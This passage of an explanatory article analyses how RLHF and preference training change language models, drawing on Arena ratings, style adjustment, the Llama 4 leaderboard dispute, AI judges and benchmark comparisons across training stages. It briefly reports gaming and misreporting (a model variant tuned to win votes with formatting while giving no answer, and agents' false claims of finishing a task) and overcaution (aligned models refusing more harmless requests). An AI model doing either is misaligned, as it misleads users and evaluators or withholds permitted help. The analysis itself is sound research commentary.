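Supervised fine-tuning caused the loss on HellaSwag, and PPO recovered some of it. On reading comprehension and translation, PPO caused most of the loss. Part of that loss may come from wording, because these tests score an answer by its overlap with an expected one, so a correct answer in a full sentence can lose points.

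To repair the losses, the researchers paired each PPO update on customers' prompts with another that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This brought the SQuAD score back to GPT-3's level and raised the HellaSwag score above it. On DROP and translation, the model regained most of what it had lost but still scored below GPT-3. Graders' preferences hardly changed, though the model gave somewhat fewer true and informative answers on TruthfulQA.

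In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, mixing in enough pretraining text reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, but even a KL penalty 100 times the usual size did not. One likely reason is that the penalty measures changes only in the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve how the model handles other text. The next section covers newer models and training recipes, which have produced different alignment taxes.

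### How Arena turns votes into ratings

InstructGPT's graders judged one developer's models. To compare assistants from many developers, the industry came to rely on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. Visitors vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The site picks the pair at random (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*).

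Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which here gives each language model a single strength β rather than scoring each answer. Arena fits the strengths to all the votes together, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched against each other. It puts the strengths on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons.

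Visitors ask about things they care about, and their questions keep changing, so developers can't prepare a model for them as easily as for a fixed test. But visitors aren't representative of the public. Many are software developers, and one released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Also, nobody checks whether the answer that wins a comparison is correct.

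A leaderboard also compares finished products that differ in much besides preference training, so a high rating can't be credited to that stage alone.

### Adjusting for style

By 2024 some results looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger ones. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, tested whether length and formatting explained this by adding them to the formula:

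P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then rescaled. The other three terms are calculated the same way from the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The division makes a 20-token difference large when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, and very small when they have 520 and 500. The fit attributes part of each win to style, and β then estimates the model's strength against an opponent writing in the same style.

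Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. One extra unit of length on the rescaled measure raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

| Model | All prompts: rank before → after | Hard prompts: rank before → after |
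|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell sharply in the ranking, so a large part of their original standing came from the style of their answers. The top model stayed first, which suggests that its lead came largely from something other than length and formatting.

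The adjustment can correct too much or too little. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right, so the formula may attribute a win to length when it came from better reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this, and planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. The formula also can't correct for any aspect of style that it leaves out. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models on the leaderboard had become more expressive.

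### Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different version to the public. According to Surge AI, Meta had tuned the leaderboard version to win votes. When asked what time it was, that version produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge AI also checked 500 votes and judged 52% of them wrong. The company sells data labelling, so it has an interest in the matter. A disputed vote also isn't necessarily an error, because visitors know what they wanted from their own question.

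Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, examined data from two million comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that in the three months before the release of Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants and Google tested 10, while academic groups tested none. A developer could then publish only its best result.

Selective publication inflates ratings even if all the variants are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that both ratings lay within the expected margin of error, roughly 20 points either way. But publishing only the highest rating favours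 variants whose errors raised their ratings. If that margin is a 95% interval, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one account and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread in quality that produced these numbers. It estimated that 50 variants and 3,000 votes give a boost of about 11 points, equivalent to winning less than 52% of comparisons, and that new votes then reduce the boost to zero.

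Choosing among variants that really differ is a bigger problem than luck. A developer who tests such variants and releases the one with the highest rating is doing best-of-N selection, with whole models in place of answers and visitors in place of the reward model. New votes won't remove the chosen variant's advantage, because visitors do prefer it. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another Cohere model that had done about equally well in internal tests. The two versions' ratings differed by 38 points, with nine models in between. LMArena considers such testing a service that helps developers find their best model. The winner may be the best model or only the most popular one, depending on how well votes reflect other qualities.

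In one experiment on that question, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with none, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from Arena conversations. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so adding Arena data brought no gain in tested knowledge.

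LMArena pointed out that this experiment involved no human votes. The objection has some merit because, although rankings on the 500 prompts closely match rankings on Arena, that match may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can tune a model to an audience without preference training.

LMArena denied the charge of favouritism. It said any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry. It promised to state the rules on private testing more clearly. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's rating would be provisional until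 the model had received 2,000 new votes.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models to visitors, far more than the 47 it listed as retired. A retired model's rating reflects the questions people asked while it was being shown. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half in January 2025, so a retired model that writes well in Russian or Chinese may be rated too low.

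### Arena's current practice

Arena is now a company, and in 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a further term to its regression to correct for each bias. The second bias suggests that hiding a model's name doesn't make a comparison fully blind, since people may recognise or prefer a familiar writing style.

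Arena has also begun to measure things other than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It ranks them using signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or asks for another attempt. One score initially counted only how well a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed that score in September, and in October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

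### When the judge is a model

Human votes take time to collect, so researchers who develop training methods often use automatic leaderboards. On AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. A developer can run the test in minutes, adjust the model and run it again, which makes it easy to tune the model to the judge.

AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and AlpacaEval now corrects for this with a regression much like Arena's. LMSYS gives its measure of length:

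z = tanh( (length_A − length_B) / s )

Here s is the typical spread of such differences across the test. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains almost nothing from further padding. The corrected win rate is what the regression predicts for answers of equal length. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that to length. The remaining 0.11 gives a corrected win rate of 53%. As with Arena's adjustment, the correction can attribute to length an advantage that came from content, and a developer can still exploit other habits that raise a model's win rate with the judge.

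In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of standard tests that they assembled. They found no correlation between the judges' preferences and measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. A judge may still be right to prefer an answer for its clarity, which such tests don't score. But a higher win rate with an AI judge is poor evidence that a training method has made a model more knowledgeable, safer or better at following instructions.

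### Is it just style?

Critics describe RLHF as style transfer, meaning that it changes how a model presents information and little else. Leaderboard evidence gives them considerable support. Two small models ranked much lower once LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, and a model trained on Arena conversations doubled its win rate without learning more facts. Singhal and colleagues' finding that a reward for length alone matched learned reward models also supports the critics' view.

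In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert accepts that much of the change is in style but argues that style still matters. He says it is closely tied to the information being conveyed, which is why a new telling of a familiar history can become a bestseller. He also argues that style is more than length. Meta's Llama 3 assistants did very well on Arena, which people generally attribute to their being more succinct and clever than other models of the time.

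Lambert compares Tülu 3's explanations of RLHF before and after one round of DPO. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs. The later one gives similar information but breaks it into numbered points, applications and challenges. It is also longer, even though the developers used a form of DPO that controls for length. Some readers would find the later answer easier to use, since the structure may save them time, while others would find it bloated because the structure adds little information.

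Lambert concedes that many research teams used preference training to raise their scores on AlpacaEval and similar automatic leaderboards without proportionate gains on Arena, which is harder to game. In 2024 one paper reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had outperformed versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Lambert considers it impossible for a model of that size to do so across a broad range of tests. Few people adopted such models, and heavy training for chat could damage a model's mathematics and coding. The developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models likewise reported that DPO improved human ratings but lowered test scores.

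Style doesn't account for all of the evidence. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when graders could check the source, and most of its gain on TruthfulQA came after supervised fine-tuning. Both results measure accuracy rather than overall preference. Starling Beta, a 2024 model, is a more ambiguous case. Its developers added only a reward model and PPO to an existing chat model, and it rose 10 places on Arena. Its answers also became longer, in a way that Lambert believes helped the people judging them, but votes alone can't confirm this.

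Some developers have since stopped choosing their models by chat scores. The Olmo 3 team chose to release a version that did better in mathematics, coding and reasoning than the one AI judges rated highest in conversation.

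## Test scores before and after preference training

A test with an answer key can be scored without relying on anyone's taste. Researchers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. They give the checkpoints from before and after a stage the same questions and compare the scores. If the two checkpoints differ only in preference training, the change in score is the effect of preference training on that test in that training run.

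This design avoids the main weakness of comparing an assistant with its base model, which is that the comparison combines the effects of every later training stage. But it measures a stage's effect only at one point in one pipeline. If the previous stage damaged a skill, preference training can seem to add that skill when it only restores it.

### What else can move a score

A program usually marks the test and looks for the answer in a particular form. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, a report on the Apertus 1.5 models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested another team's model on multiple-choice questions about diagrams. It scored 15.8%, because about three quarters of the time it replied in prose instead of giving the requested letter. A more tolerant marking program gave the same answers 64.3%. Training this model to reply with a letter would therefore raise its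 score sharply, even if its understanding of diagrams did not improve.

Other tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed continuations, without having it write an answer. All of these continuations may be unlikely for a model trained to chat. Anthropic's researchers had this problem in 2022 when they tried to measure gender bias with openings such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the other models to continue with a gendered word, so the result would have been mostly due to chance.

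Scores also depend on the prompt and the test settings. Base models often need a few solved examples to show them what to do, while assistants are designed for requests in a chat format. Xu and colleagues warn that the default settings of common test software suit base models and understate the scores of later checkpoints, partly by cutting off long answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fixing the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did.

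Test scores are worth comparing only if they come from the same set-up, because even one checkpoint can have two very different scores. For example, the final 70-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 88.6% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, in the team's comparison of training stages, but 70.3% in its release evaluation.

Chance affects scores more on small tests. AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. In one series of tests, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model went from 0% to 16.7% on the 2024 questions during preference training, a difference of five questions. Repeating a test several times removes some of the chance variation that comes from sampling answers, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

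Developers also use test scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. This inflates the chosen checkpoint's score for the same reason that publishing only the best of several variants inflates a rating on Arena. Held-out tests, which nobody consulted when making these choices, don't have this bias.

Finally, a drop in test scores can come from a mistake. The Apertus team left an extra stage of training on the project's written principles out of the release because it seemed to make the larger model worse at mathematics. They later found that the drop came from two runs using different settings for splitting text into tokens. With the settings corrected, most abilities stayed the same.

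### Small models lost and large ones gained

OpenAI's InstructGPT had scored lower on several public tests, a drop known as the alignment tax, which raised the question of whether this would happen to every model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on crowd workers' comparisons. They did not use supervised fine-tuning on written answers, but they did first train the model to act as if it had always been given a standing prompt. Their results therefore come closer than most to isolating the effect of training on human preferences.

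"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compared models on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Without solved examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average score of small models and raised the average score of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With solved examples, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. This suggests that much of the gain came from understanding what kind of answer was expected, which solved examples also show. If RLHF had taught the models new facts, their scores should have risen with both kinds of prompt.

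Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" but gave reasons for caution. They listed the possible answers in each multiple-choice prompt, which helped large models and hurt small ones. They considered the resulting sudden improvement with model size arguably misleading. The crowd workers had also judged the output of 52-billion-parameter models, so their comparisons may have suited models of that size better.

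The choice of tests may explain some of the difference from InstructGPT. InstructGPT's largest losses from reinforcement learning came on tests that compare the model's wording with an expected answer, while most of Anthropic's tests asked the model to choose among given answers. Anthropic's large RLHF models did worse than the base models only on TriviaQA, which asks for a short written answer.

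Programming was a good test of whether the training carried over to other skills, because the crowd workers' conversations contained almost no code. The researchers gave the ordinary conversational RLHF to models they had already fine-tuned on Python. HumanEval scores fell for small models and rose modestly for large ones. But adding a couple of code examples to the original code model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, so the training had apparently made the model more likely or better able to use its programming skill without improving the skill much. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF model did no better than the original.

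Imitation may cause more of the alignment tax than reinforcement learning does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of one partly pretrained checkpoint on mathematics, either by imitating solutions or by reinforcement learning. On six tests outside mathematics, the copies trained by imitation lost 4 to 8 points on average, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning stayed about level. Because the reward was for mathematics, the experiment doesn't show that a reward based on preferences is equally harmless. InstructGPT's losses came partly from imitation and partly from reinforcement learning.

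### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

This is strong evidence about one kind of ability in one model. Answering multiple-choice questions requires knowledge and some reasoning, but a user also needs the model to work out what a vague request means, explain its answer and leave out things it doesn't know. OpenAI reported that the same post-training improved factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, which these exams don't measure well. It gave no details of the training method, so the comparison may also include stages other than preference training.

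### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it picks. Suppose a base model gives its chosen answers a probability of 80% on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. After further training, it gives its chosen answers 95% and gets 82 right. Its accuracy has improved by 2 percentage points, but a user who trusts its confidence will now expect 13 more correct answers than it gets.

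Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which cites OpenAI's GPT-4 results. The exam average doesn't reflect this loss of calibration because an exam counts only which answer the model picks.

The formula for the ideal optimum suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right on 60% of such questions. If the reward model scores A one point higher, training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. At β = 0.1, the probability exceeds 99.9%. A is the model's most likely answer before and after training, so that answer is still right 60% of the time. The KL penalty limits the change,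 but the objective doesn't reward the model for keeping its probabilities accurate.

RLHF probably isn't the only cause. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it, so the chat format contributes. Most tests also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. With four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will tend to favour those that guess.

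### Three open recipes

Recent open projects publish more of the intermediate steps. Their pipelines use different steps in different orders, and AI graders make most of the judgements.

For Apertus 1.5, preference training came after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team collected answers from 24 models of very different sizes to about 246,000 prompts. An AI grader rated each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt formed a pair. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on these pairs with ordinary DPO, then used online DPO, which builds pairs from the model's own new answers. The 8-billion-parameter model received only online DPO.

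In Amazon's eight-stage *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the stage they call RLHF last because its reward, an AI judge's opinion of open-ended answers, is the easiest to exploit. They used no new human annotation. The table compares scores immediately before and after preference training in both projects.

| Ability and test | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
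| Knowledge (MMLU) | 66.6 → 70.7 | 72.0 → 77.2 | – |
| Advanced science (GPQA, held out for Apertus) | 29.7 → 31.2 | 32.1 → 31.2 | – |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 39.7 → 44.6 | 45.8 → 52.8 | – |
| Mathematics (GSM8K-Platinum, held out) | 78.0 → 79.6 | 87.1 → 83.3 | – |
| Code (HumanEval) | 86.0 → 83.2 | 91.8 → 88.6 | – |
| Code (MBPP) | 51.6 → 51.2 | 56.4 → 62.2 | – |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 69.1 → 71.1 | 75.2 → 66.7 | – |
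| Instruction following (IFEval) | 85.8 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 89.8 | – |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | – | – | 37.2 → 37.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 20.6 → 32.7 | 25.9 → 59.4 | – |
| Chat (Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts) | – | – | 83.1 → 89.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | – | – | 38.6 → 53.0 |

Chat scores rose far more than most others, and all of them came from an AI judge. On tests with answer keys, some scores rose by several points and others fell, sometimes within the same subject. Several Rufus-Air cells are empty because Chang and colleagues tested each training stage mainly on the abilities it was meant to improve. Rufus-Air's scores on other tests changed between earlier stages and the finished model, but those changes span two or more stages, so they can't be attributed to preference training alone.

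Olmo 3's training follows a different order, with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage for the version that writes out its reasoning. Each of their synthetic preference pairs contrasts a better answer with a clearly worse one. DPO on these pairs improved the model, while further supervised fine-tuning on the better answers alone made it worse.

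Imitation and DPO can have opposite effects when trained on the same answers because they use different information. Imitation trains the model to copy the better answer, including any flaws in it. If that answer is no better than what the model already writes, copying it can only make the model worse. DPO uses the difference between the two answers, which can show the direction of improvement even if neither is excellent. The Apertus team worked from the same idea, known as the delta learning hypothesis. Ettinger and colleagues also found that DPO gave the model a better starting point for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so a test taken straight after DPO may miss part of its benefit.

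### Knowledge, mathematics and the length of answers

The verifiable-reward stage lowered the larger Apertus model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 75.1 to 72.0. DPO then raised the score by 5.2 points, but more than half of that gain only made up for the earlier loss.

The length of its answers followed the same path. On three chat tests, they averaged 367 tokens after supervised fine-tuning, 253 after reinforcement learning and 495 after the first, offline round of DPO. Many of the team's knowledge and mathematics tests let the model reason before it answers, and a model that has learned to be brief may skip steps it needs. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, also fell during reinforcement learning, from 46.3 to 44.4, and then rose to 56.9. DPO plausibly restored and extended the model's habit of working through a problem. The gain in accuracy would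 then come from more reasoning rather than new knowledge. This remains an inference because the lengths were measured on chat prompts, not on the knowledge tests.

Mathematics scores also improved during the reinforcement learning stage, while the 70B model's chat answers were getting shorter, so answer length alone doesn't determine the score.

A drop in broken output, such as endless repetition, may explain another part of the gain. During preference training, the share of broken answers fell from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger model. If broken answers always count as wrong, were equally common on every test, and are right as often as the rest once repaired, the repair alone would add about 4.5 points to the average score, compared with an actual rise of 5.9 on the team's development tests. For the smaller model, the share fell only from 1.7% to 0.6%, which could add less than a point. Its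 average rose by 5.5, so preference training must have also improved its scores in some other way.

The grader may have passed on some of its own ability. The prompts included mathematics, code and reasoning problems, and a capable AI grader can often identify the correct solution. The smaller model trained only on its own answers, so it couldn't imitate a better model's solutions, but it learned which of its attempts a 27-billion-parameter grader preferred. The mathematics gain is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn from ordinary human graders, particularly if they don't check the working.

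### Development tests and held-out tests

The Apertus team ran 37 development tests, which it used to guide its decisions, and six others that it never consulted when choosing checkpoints. The table gives the change in average score at each stage, in percentage points.

| Stage and model | Development tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards, 8B | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Verifiable rewards, 70B | +3.1 | +2.5 |
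| Preference training, 8B | +5.5 | +2.4 |
| Preference training, 70B | +5.9 | +0.7 |

Almost all of the gain from verifiable rewards carried over to the held-out tests, but most of the gain from preference training did not. At 70B, much of this difference, though perhaps not all of it, comes from what the two sets test rather than from tuning on the development tests. The development set includes chat, tool use and agreement with the project's written principles, where preference training had its largest effects, and the held-out set includes none of these. On the development tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, preference training added only 2.3, 2.7 and 4.8 points to the larger model's scores.

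With only six tests, one can also dominate the average. During preference training, the smaller model gained 10.0 points on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams written for people, and an average of 0.9 on the other five tests. The larger model gained 11.0 points on AGIEval, but during the verifiable-reward stage. Because these gains were similar in size but came at different stages, they may reflect how the models present their answers as much as what they can work out.

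Whether preference training seems to improve the larger model's mathematics depends on the test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model's score barely changed, from 84.7 to 84.8. Its score fell by 3.8 points on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of the same set, and rose by 7.0 points on the harder MATH problems.

Some of the improvement extended beyond the training conditions. Both Apertus models can write out hidden reasoning before they answer, but the team switched this mode off during preference training. Held-out scores measured with the mode on still rose during that stage, by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger.

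### Instruction following and code

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Rewarding a model directly for following them works well, and preference training seems to add little afterwards. The verifiable-reward stage raised the larger Apertus model's IFEval score by 7.3 points, and DPO then lowered it by 1.0 point. In Rufus-Air, a dedicated instruction-following stage added 14.0 points on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind. After four more stages, including RLHF, the score was 0.9 points lower.

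*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with a mixed reward. For each prompt, one AI model wrote a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and another wrote small programs to test any requirement that code could check. During reinforcement learning, an AI grader applied the checklist and also gave each answer an overall mark. Four existing models improved by 2.1 to 12.1 points on IFEval and 3.4 to 7.9 on IFBench. The researchers averaged three runs, and the gains were larger than the spread between them. But the programs checked the same kind of requirement as the tests, so much of the improvement may have come from these verifiable rewards rather than from the grader's scores.

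The evidence on code is mixed. Both Apertus models lost about 3 points on HumanEval during DPO. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the larger model gained 5.8 points and the smaller one stayed level. Conversational RLHF had given Anthropic's large models a modest gain in coding. Preference training can evidently bring out or impair programming skill, but neither project found the large, consistent improvement that it produced in chat.

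### Chat scores and writing

Rufus-Air's creative writing score rose by 14.4 points in the RLHF stage, while its web research score stayed level. The stage appears to have weakened other abilities only slightly. On two more research tests, taken just before and after the stage, one score stayed at 51.1 and the other fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Rufus-Air still scored lower for creative writing (53.0) than the assistant released by the base model's developer (60.3).

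An extra training stage on the project's principles raised the smaller Apertus model's AlpacaEval score by 10.0 points but lowered its MATH score by 3.2 and its average on the held-out tests by 0.9. A developer can therefore learn very little from a jump in chat scores about how a model's mathematics or knowledge has changed.

These scores are also partly circular, because AI graders supplied the training signal and AI judges that favor some of the same qualities scored the results. Weng and colleagues raised one small model's score on a creative writing test by 20.4 points this way. The writing may well have improved, but a blind comparison by human readers would be stronger evidence.

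### Truthfulness, refusals and bias

To measure factual precision, researchers split a long answer into single claims and check each one against evidence. They usually report the share of claims that the evidence supports, but this share can change greatly depending on how they treat refusals.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tested this on 500 requests for a biography. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a small model scored 34.1 on FActScore, a common measure of factual precision. When the researchers removed from the training answers any claim that the base model couldn't reliably recall, the score rose to 76.4. But the new model refused 252 of the requests, and the measure counted every refusal as fully supported. Among the claims it did make, the supported share rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, while the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to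 2,561.

That experiment concerned imitation, but measurements of preference training can mislead in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that their alignment stages sharply increased refusals of harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones. A model that learns to refuse more often can gain factual precision without gaining knowledge. Refusing is still often better than inventing a biography. A fair comparison needs the number of correct claims, the share of claims that are correct and the number of refusals.

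Results on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, are more favourable to RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised their large models' scores, and that the gains increased with model size. Telling crowd workers to choose helpful and honest answers probably helped. They still didn't expect RLHF to be the best way to make a model honest.

Results on social bias are harder to interpret. Anthropic's RLHF models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers couldn't tell whether differences between groups had changed. On a revised test, the models' gender biases closely matched those of the underlying language models. A more positive tone therefore doesn't guarantee fairer answers. The same kind of training can also affect two models from one family quite differently. In Apertus, the score on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies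 on stereotypes when answering questions, rose from 68.1 to 80.5 for the larger model but only from 67.4 to 67.8 for the smaller one.

### Who supplied the judgements

The clearest results from human comparisons date from 2022, when Anthropic and OpenAI trained models that are weak by today's standards. The newer projects publish results for more stages of training but rely on AI graders or synthetic pairs. Applying their results to human feedback assumes that people would have preferred much the same answers. That seems reasonable for tone and layout, but less so for a long proof or program, where a capable AI grader may notice errors that a hurried person would miss.

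The leading closed developers don't appear to publish comparable results for each training stage. GPT-4's exam comparison is a partial exception, but it covers only the model before and after post-training and is now more than three years old. Chang and colleagues complain that even developers who release their models' weights usually describe post-training in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it.

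## Comparisons with the pretrained model: was the ability already there?

A higher test score after training doesn't show whether the model learned something new or only became more likely to use what it already knew. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, summarises the elicitation view as the idea that a base model has latent abilities and later training draws them out. Researchers test this by looking for the ability in the base model. They put examples in its prompt, train it to imitate a small set of good answers, or generate many answers to one question and check whether any is correct.

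If the pretrained model shows an ability with a simple prompt and few attempts, that is good evidence that it had the ability before RLHF. A failure is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, since a better prompt or more attempts might have worked.

### A thousand good answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training as an assistant, teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

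"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 requests and answers, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the request, including 25 that were excellent.

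Imitation evidently achieves a lot with few examples. The result is weaker evidence about preference training, because the researchers never applied it to LIMA and so could not measure what it would add. DaVinci003 also started from a different base model. LIMA's training did use a kind of human judgement. From Stack Exchange, the researchers took only the top answer to each question, and only if users had voted its score up to at least 10, so users had in effect already compared the answers. In a side experiment, a smaller model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher for helpfulness, on a six-point scale, than one trained on unfiltered answers.

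### A few examples in the prompt

Training on even a thousand examples changes the model's weights, so it could in principle add something new. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did not change the weights in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured how much an assistant's choice of words differs from its base model's. They had Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base Llama 2 model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token Llama 2 Chat chose next.

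The token the assistant chose was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly words that convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

These figures may overstate what the base model could do on its own. It was given the assistant's text at every step, so it only had to continue an answer that the assistant had begun. Without that text, it might have repeated the question or made up another one. In an answer of 200 tokens, the remaining 7.8% is also about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose, and one of those can decide whether the answer is right.

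The researchers then tried to make a pretrained model behave like an assistant using only a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. OpenAI models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 averaged 3.33 with a plain prompt and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for the RLHF version. At 7 billion parameters, the RLHF version scored slightly higher than the base version with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33.

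URIAL still drew on preference training, because the researchers wrote its sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, numbered points and a closing summary. They chose this style because people find it appealing, and they supposed that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from its reward model. A capable base model can therefore pick up a style from three examples once somebody knows which style people like, and preference training is one way to find out. Lin and colleagues also accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

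### Where small interventions fall short

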